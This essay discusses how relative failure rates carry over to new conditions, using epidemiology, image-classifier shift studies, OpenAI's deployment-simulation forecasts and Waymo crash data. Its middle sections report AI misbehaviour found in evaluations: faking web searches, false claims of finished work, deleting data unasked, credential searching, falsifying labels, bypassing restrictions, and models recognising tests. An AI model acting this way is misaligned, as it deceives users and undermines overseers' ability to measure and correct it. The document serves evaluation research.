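When a treatment works in a trial, doctors still have to guess what it will do for patients with a different baseline risk. Epidemiologists have long argued about which measure of effect to carry over, and Colnet and colleagues cite a dozen publications from 2017 to 2022 that recommend different practices. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, describe a constant risk ratio as the generally accepted assumption and a constant odds ratio as the alternative, and say both rest on purely empirical considerations. Their own model implies that patients at moderate risk gain most in absolute terms, whereas a constant risk ratio implies that patients at the highest risk do.

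The main argument for the risk ratio is that, by the identity above, the overall ratio is an average of the group ratios and so always lies within their range. An overall odds ratio can fall outside that range. In a made-up example from Colnet and colleagues, a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 6 among both women and men, but by only 3.9 in the two groups combined. The risk ratios are 3.0 for women, 5.8 for men and 3.7 overall. The overall odds ratio can therefore change with the mix of groups even when every group has the same odds ratio.

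Supporters of the odds ratio can point out that it gives the same comparison whether one counts failures or successes. Switching between them simply inverts the odds ratio, but the new risk ratio can't be calculated from the old one alone. If A fails on 1% of inputs and B on 0.1%, B's failure rate is one-tenth of A's, but its success rate is only 1.009 times A's. A constant odds ratio also never implies an impossible rate. If B fails twice as often as A on one type of input, and A's failure rate on that type rises to 60%, a constant risk ratio would put B's at 120%. In a case-control study, researchers select people who already have a disease and compare them with people who don't, so they can't measure risk directly. Rosendaal and Reitsma note that the odds ratio is the only measure researchers can estimate from such a study.

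In 1958 Mindel Sheps suggested choosing the measure of effect according to what the treatment does. Colnet and colleagues develop her idea using Russian roulette. Playing once kills one-sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived. If 1% would have died anyway, the risk of death rises to 17.5%, a risk ratio of 17.5. If half would have died anyway, it rises to 58%, a risk ratio of 1.17. The ratio of survival rates is 5/6 in both cases. A purely harmful treatment of this kind has a stable ratio of good outcomes, and a treatment that prevents a fixed share of bad outcomes has a stable ratio of bad outcomes.

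This applies to updates of an AI system. A filter that blocks 90% of serious failures, whatever the input, gives a relative change of 0.1 on any distribution. A bug that spoils 1 in 100,000 otherwise good conversations behaves like Russian roulette. It adds about one failure per 100,000 conversations whatever the old failure rate was, so the absolute increase carries over to deployment but the ratio does not. If the old version fails 3 times per 100,000, the new one fails 4 times, which is a third more often, but if the old version fails 30 times, the new one fails 31 times, which is only 3% more often.

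Most new models probably remove some failures and introduce others, in which case no single measure of the change has to stay constant. Colnet and colleagues show that overall results are not enough to determine how much of each has happened. They find that the difference between two rates is generally the easiest measure to transfer, because it requires information only about the characteristics that change the treatment's effect. They make an exception for cases like Russian roulette, where the difference depends on the baseline risk. A filter that blocks a fixed share of failures is another exception, because the number it prevents is proportional to the number that would have occurred.

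### Ratios at different severity thresholds

A relative change can also depend on the severity threshold, even with no shift in inputs. Suppose the size of each system's errors follows an exponential distribution. If a share c of conversations contains an error and the average error is m dollars, the tail error rate at threshold τ is c × e^(−τ/m). The new version's rate divided by the old version's is then

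R(τ) = (c_new/c_old) × e^(τ(1/m_old − 1/m_new)).

In the table, the old version makes errors in 1% of conversations, with an average of $200, and the new version makes errors in 0.2%, with an average of $400.

| Threshold | Old version, per 100,000 | New version, per 100,000 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| $500 | 82 | 57 | 0.70 |
| $1,000 | 6.7 | 16 | 2.4 |
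| $2,000 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 30 |

The new version makes one-fifth as many errors, but it fails more often at thresholds above about $640. The relative change would be the same at every threshold only if the average error size were the same for both versions. An evaluator who measured the ratio at a low threshold, where failures are plentiful, and assumed that it also applied to the worst cases would mistake a 2.4-fold increase in the failure rate at $1,000 for an 80% reduction.

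A shift in severity has a similar effect. If prices double and every error doubles in size, a $1,000 threshold covers every error that used to be $500 or more. Both versions' error rates at that threshold rise, but the relative change falls from 2.4 to 0.70, so the new version goes from worse than the old one to better.

### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence that comparisons between models hold under a shift concerns average accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard labelled image collections. Small differences between the old and new test sets still changed the accuracy of image classifiers substantially. But each model's new accuracy, plotted against its old accuracy, fell almost exactly on a line, so models that did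 better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this more widely, with over 3,000 trained models. It used probit scales for both accuracies because the lines fitted better. For 219 models tested on the new version of ImageNet, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). For 162 models that classified satellite images, trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it explained 98.4%. Varying a model's design, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

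They also offered a simple theory, in which the pictures in each of two classes follow a bell curve in many dimensions and the shift changes the distance between the classes and the spread within them. On the probit scale, any linear classifier's accuracy after the shift is then close to a straight-line function of its accuracy before. This depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the models. The relationship can break down if the shift comes from an adversary who knows the models, such as someone searching for prompts that defeat a particular chatbot.

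The original study contained exceptions. In one, models classified tissue samples as containing a tumour or not, and the shift was to a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures reduced R² to 0.44, but noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures gave 0.93. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch had an R² of 0.54, and models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line.

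Later work connected some of the exceptions to shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with coloured digits, in which colour partly predicted the answer. More accurate models also did better after the shift when few training labels were wrong, but they did worse when many were wrong, unless training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

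### Groups on which better models do worse

The line can also hide large groups of inputs on which the comparison reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, then used optimisation to select the shifted test cases for which accuracy before and after the shift was most negatively correlated. They checked each selection on models not used to choose it.

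In one dataset, 1,800 models judged whether chest X-rays showed a medical finding, and were also tested on X-rays from a different source. Over all 71,433 X-rays from that source, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a selected group of 55,000 of the new images (77%), it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on this group. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. In other datasets, the selected group made up about half of the shifted data for online comments that models classified as toxic or not, and 6% for a collection of drawings and photographs.

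These groups are not just collections of hard cases, because the correlation was close to zero among the most frequently misclassified images and strongly positive in random selections. The researchers chose the images to produce a reversal, so the results show that one can happen on much of a dataset, but not that any hospital will receive that mix of patients. Models that match images to text and had no specific training on these tasks still showed positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected groups. Salaudeen and colleagues don't count this as evidence of robustness, because such models may have been trained on all of the data or none of it. In the preprint, they say that the overall correlation is "often" an artifact of mixing different cases, but in the conference version they say only that it "can be".

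*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most benchmarks where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are strongly correlated don't contain the kind of shift that would expose harmful shortcuts. The paper derives conditions under which a shift does expose them, and under those conditions the correlation disappears. A strong correlation on a benchmark may therefore result more from the benchmark's choice of shift than from the models.

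*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources when the link between the source and the correct answer changes. It measures accuracy on the worst-performing group, which is closer to a tail measure than average accuracy is. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the shift was not strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy after it. Five runs are too few to establish that there is no relationship, but the result doesn't support relying on one.

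*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares ways to predict whether a program written by a language model is correct. Methods trained on the model's internal states did better than the model's own confidence when the programming language stayed the same, but lost most of that lead when the language changed. The lead fell to about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder and to zero for gpt-oss, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

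### From average accuracy to the tail

A correlation in average accuracy gives some reason to expect that the system with fewer errors overall will still have fewer after a similar shift, but it doesn't imply that the ratio of the two systems' error rates will stay constant. That ratio usually changes when the relationship is linear on a probit scale, as the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.01% showed.

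The prediction for rare errors also depends heavily on the line's slope. Suppose two lines both predict that a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 61% after the shift. With a slope of 1, error rates of 0.1% and 0.01% become 1.8% and 0.33%, a ratio of 5.6. With a slope of 0.9, they become 2.8% and 0.67%, a ratio of 4.2. The two lines are nearly the same for models with accuracies near 90%, so a line fitted to those models is a poor guide to models that fail once in 10,000 inputs.

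Even a perfect prediction of the overall error rate would not determine the rate of severe failures, because they are too rare to affect accuracy much. The ranking of two systems by severe failures could reverse while both points stayed close to the line.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another, and their errors were common enough to count in an ordinary test. Language models receive requests that vary over time and between groups of users. As of April 2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) noted that nobody had yet studied at scale how well language models perform under such natural shifts.

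## Forecasts and outcomes for deployed language models

In June 2026 OpenAI published a study of natural shifts in its own ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, then measured how often they did so after release. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
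2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader (here GPT-5) count the failures in each known category. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

This is direct counting on the new model's replies, with the previous model's conversations as the test distribution. These inputs can differ from the ones the new model later receives, because users may ask it for different things and the replayed conversations contain the old model's earlier replies. The simulation stops after one new reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

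The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the rest were misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies. Most of these failures are rare, but they may not be severe, since the grader recorded only whether a reply belonged to a category. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so the results apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

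### How close the forecasts were

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases and 20 categories. Part of that correlation comes from large differences between categories that tend to persist from one model to the next. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the worst errors at "roughly 10x".

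The paper also reports a larger forecasting error. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, which the researchers call calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better forecast, too low by a factor of only about 3.

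Forecasts of direction were more accurate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test of forbidden content, which uses difficult prompts from real users that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine categories and three releases, 13 of the 27 changes were at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

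Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were in the extremism category. None of the models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7 of 10. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right on 20 and the difficult prompts on 16.

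### The preregistered tests

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts, which means they filed the predictions and the planned statistical tests publicly in advance. The first test asked whether the simulation would beat a forecast that every rate stays where it was for GPT-5.2. The second asked whether it would beat forecasts from the difficult prompts. To turn a difficult-prompt score into a rate, they fitted a line for each category,

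log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is its rate in real use. Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model.

They scored a forecast rate p against the K failures among N real replies with the penalty

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N,

which is smallest on average when p is the true rate. They then averaged the difference between two methods' penalties over the categories. To get a p-value, they reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the real one did.

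The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

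| Stage | Against the previous rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After both corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The simulation did not beat the previous rate at any stage. After the corrections, its average penalty was slightly higher. The second test's final p-value is below the usual 5% limit, but Williams and colleagues advise against calling it confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. About three quarters of the simulation's advantage in that test came from two categories. In one of them, non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had failed on none of the difficult prompts, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures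 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

The penalty also gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. In the first test, fabricated facts counted over 70 times as much as extremism. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate on extremism but less accurate on fabricated facts. But multiplicative errors, which treat all categories alike, lead to much the same conclusion. The median multiplicative error, calculated from the paper's rates for GPT-5.4, is about 1.5 for both methods.

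The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4 above the detection threshold of about 3 per 100,000, as a third hypothesis had predicted.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in categories chosen for having changed that much. Before a release, an evaluator knows only the predicted changes. In the 27 comparisons for forbidden content, the simulation predicted about 12 changes of 1.5-fold or more. It got the direction right for 10 of them, and 7 were that large.

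### Ratios between successive models

The paper's appendix gives each model's rate in real use, in simulation and on the difficult prompts. The ratios below are calculated by dividing the new model's rate by the old model's.

| Release and category | In real use | In simulation | On difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hate | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, harassment | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
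| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, extremism | 17.9 | 1.9 | No failures |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 0.56 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, hate | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, violent wrongdoing | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, hate | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.4 |

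The extremism ratio is based on very few cases. GPT-5's rate in real use was 0.1 per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.1's was 2.0, so a few more or fewer cases would change the ratio several-fold.

The simulation usually underestimated large changes. Of the 13 real changes of at least 1.5-fold, it predicted ten in the right direction but too small, two almost exactly, and one, GPT-5.2's sexual content, in the wrong direction. Some underestimation is expected because these cases were chosen for their large real changes, and chance makes some of those look larger than they were. Each model's real rate also comes from its own period of use, so a different mix of users or a new system prompt affects the real ratio but may not affect the simulated one.

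Excluding extremism, the simulated ratio differed from the real one by a median factor of 1.3, the same error as a forecast of no change (a ratio of 1). The ratio from the difficult prompts was off by a median factor of 1.8. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast only among the ten large changes, where the median errors were factors of 1.6 for the simulation, 2.0 for no change and 2.3 for the difficult prompts.

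Scores on the difficult prompts also vary between reports. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the difficult hate prompts, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the next model, reports 7.3%. With the card's scores, the ratio of GPT-5.2's failure rate to GPT-5.1's is 0.38 instead of 0.13, much closer to the 0.47 in real use. The card says that it tests the latest versions of older models and that scores vary somewhat between runs.

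### Difficult cases compared with production

An earlier update also allows a comparison of difficult prompts and real use. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates how much less often replies fell short of OpenAI's guidelines in real use after the update, and gives scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The middle column below converts those scores into reductions in failures.

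| Area | Reduction in real use | Reduction on difficult conversations | Reduction relative to GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (failures fell from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

For self-harm, the reductions in the difficult conversations and in real use are nearly the same. In the other two areas, the difficult conversations overstated the improvement, because the share of failures that remained after the update was about three times as high in real use (35% against 11%, and 20% against 6%). The clinicians' ratings are not comparable with the other columns because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, instead of the August version of GPT-5.

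OpenAI built these tests around conversations that existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), which is one likely reason for the gap. Such a set contains many of the failures that an update aims to fix and few inputs on which only the new model fails. The choice of difficult cases also affects the measured improvement. The addendum splits self-harm into two other tests, on which failures fell by 47% and 44%.

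The reductions in real use are also uncertain. The post gives no failure counts or intervals for them. OpenAI was also adding other safeguards in the same period, including sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the 65% reduction for self-harm reflects more than the change of model. Conversations of this kind are rare, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The rate per user is therefore seven times the rate per message.

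### Replay errors and input shift

Williams and colleagues divided each GPT-5.4 forecast error into two parts by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. The error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast/actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / rate in real use).

All of these rates are for GPT-5.4, and the first three are simulated. The first ratio compares rates that differ only in their inputs, so it measures distribution shift. The second compares a simulation with real use on inputs from the same period, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces ChatGPT. The errors from distribution shift and from the simulation can partly cancel.

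The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, where the total error was 21-fold, the simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

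The shift in inputs between GPT-5.2's conversations (December and January) and GPT-5.4's (March) changed no category's rate by more than about 2.5-fold. That is reassuring for an evaluator who needs only the right order of magnitude. But if a new model fails half as often as the old one and a shift raises only the new model's rate 2.5-fold, the new model will fail more often than the old one. The decomposition covers one model's rates, so it doesn't show whether the same shift would have moved two models' rates together. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what models can do.

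Failure rates also varied while the model stayed the same. In a typical category, the weekly rates for one model varied more than the average rate changed from that model to the next. The change between models was larger only among the most variable categories. OpenAI updated system prompts and other settings during these periods, so changes in users' requests don't explain all of the variation. Whatever the cause, anyone who compares one week before a release with one week after can mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

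### Models that recognise a test

Because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

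| Source of conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive the classifications. A model that can identify an evaluation when asked may not think about whether it is in one during its normal work, so the last two columns are more relevant to its behaviour. The 26.8% is an average over 15 tests, and about 97% of the cases come from one of them, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the other 14, GPT-5.2 never mentioned being in a test.

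The scheming tests come from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, including in unfamiliar environments. A lower rate of covert actions in these tests could mean that the training worked everywhere, or it could be partly due to the model getting better at recognising the tests. We can't tell which from Williams and colleagues' figures, because they are for a later model and measure awareness of being tested rather than its effect on covert actions. They do show that the test inputs are very different from ordinary use, so applying a relative change measured on them to deployment would require separate evidence.

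### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with the public WildChat dataset, whose conversations were by then two to three years old. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance (p = 0.0025).

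Sheahan and Carroll added two older models in their blog post and, for each of 18 categories, ranked the models by failure rate on WildChat and again by failure rate in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the replays, at about the same rate as in real use, although the original conversations could not have contained it.

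Sheahan and Carroll report that the forecasts' multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger for six categories they connect with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background, than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless the two figures use different kinds of average. Larger errors for the agentic categories are plausible, since WildChat consists of short chats, about two thirds of them with at most two user messages. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is less common than in OpenAI's coding product, so Sheahan and Carroll did not test WildChat on the agents for which it is least suitable.

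Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects severe failures, or that Petri's overall score may depend mainly on ordinary failures. They didn't compare either ranking with failure rates in the other companies' real traffic, so the agreement doesn't validate forecasts for those companies' models.

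### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the model's April 2026 system card and warned that some estimates had significant biases. It has not been able to check the forecasts fairly because later changes to the simulation meant they were no longer comparable with the real rates, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI forecast changes relative to GPT-5.5 by dividing Sol's simulated rate by GPT-5.5's. If the simulation overstates both rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. Replaying GPT-5.5's conversations gave median errors of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but these figures don't show whether the errors are the same for both models. The forecasts included 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work.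 OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

Replaying agents is harder because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. The original study used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without access to the original session and code, the rate was 11.6%. In later tests, the rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

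The coding simulations also grade severity. Level 3 of 4 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulations predicted more Level 3 behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it found increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored its employees' real use. This is direct evidence that a relative change in severe failures can carry over from simulation to real use. However, some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on the old model's inputs.

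OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same method to 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, a ratio of 0.47 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.70. For the milder levels 1 and 2, the ratio was 0.70. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed this awareness changed Astra's reduction in severe flags only slightly, from 53% to 57%. This check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express in its reasoning.

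The same card reports tests of the two models in settings that OpenAI or Apollo designed to provoke failures. The ratios are calculated from its figures.

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks, severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.47 |
| Office tasks, with rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% | 0.38 |
| Office tasks, without those rules | 18.8% | 3.4% | 0.18 |
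| Getting around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% | 0.30 |
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo's test) | 36% | 0.17% | 0.005 |
| Attacking a decoy system during a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% | 0 |

The results vary partly because the tests measure different behaviours. The two rows on office tasks are easier to compare because they differ mainly in whether the models had standing instructions about when to ask the user for approval. For unauthorised transactions alone, Astra's rate was 0.18 times Sol's without the instructions and 0.58 times with them. The instructions helped Sol much more than Astra, which removed much of the difference between the models.

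The wording of instructions can also greatly change how often a single model fails. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

In Apollo's test, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. This suggests a 200-fold improvement, compared with about twofold in the replayed coding tasks. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

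## Crash rates of automated vehicles across cities and severities

Driverless taxis have a more public failure record than language models. US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so researchers can count failures at several fixed severity levels and compare them with human drivers' crashes in the same cities. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, publishes. Its competitors publish little or none.

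### The miles needed

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, concluded that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The US death rate at the time was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. If their true rate were 20% below the human one, a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was lower. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, Paddock said that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles.

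By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It was adding about 50 million a quarter, so the total had probably passed 300 million by October. Waymo can therefore meet Kalra and Paddock's smallest mileage requirements, but only because it put the cars into service first. Test driving still cannot provide this evidence before release, as Kalra and Paddock argued.

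Prior confidence in a car's design can reduce these requirements, as in the conservative Bayesian methods described earlier. But a researcher who works on such methods concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety mailing list).

Measuring the rate of minor crashes takes far fewer miles of driving than measuring the rate of severe ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board as enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity collisions.

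Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to December 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about one in that distance, with a 33% chance of none. Waymo's record is compatible with a fatal crash rate up to 2.7 times the human rate.

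At the same human rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had had at most one. The chance of a count that low would be about 66% if Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human rate, and about 20% if it were 50% below.

### Reductions at three severity levels

The table covers all of Waymo's driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. The counts are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

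| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These categories overlap, since a crash with a serious injury also counts as an injury crash. Waymo had 18% as many injury crashes as expected from human drivers, and 5% as many serious-injury crashes. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% of those expected from human drivers. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Estimating the reduction in serious-injury crashes from the reduction in all injury crashes would therefore have given the right direction but too small a reduction.

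Differences between crash types may explain part of the gap. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The difference was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's, and many are probably low-speed bumps. In most of them another driver seems to have hit the Waymo car, and Waymo's software can do less to prevent that. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo car was struck in 13 and struck the other vehicle in 2.

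*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), summarises an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. That analysis also found the largest reduction at intersections. Its miles are part of the 271 million, so the two results are not independent.

The overall reduction depends on the local mix of crashes because the ratios differ so much between crash types. If rear-end crashes were a third of human injury crashes instead of a sixth, and each type's ratio stayed the same, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 75% instead of 82%.

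The larger reduction that Teoh and colleagues found for injury crashes (81%, against 63% for crashes without injury) could also come entirely from empty cars, since driverless cars often travel without passengers and so have fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes they considered serious enough to report to police, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Only property was damaged in 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one and 58% of those with human drivers. The share of crashes that caused injuries was therefore no lower for occupied Waymos than for human drivers.

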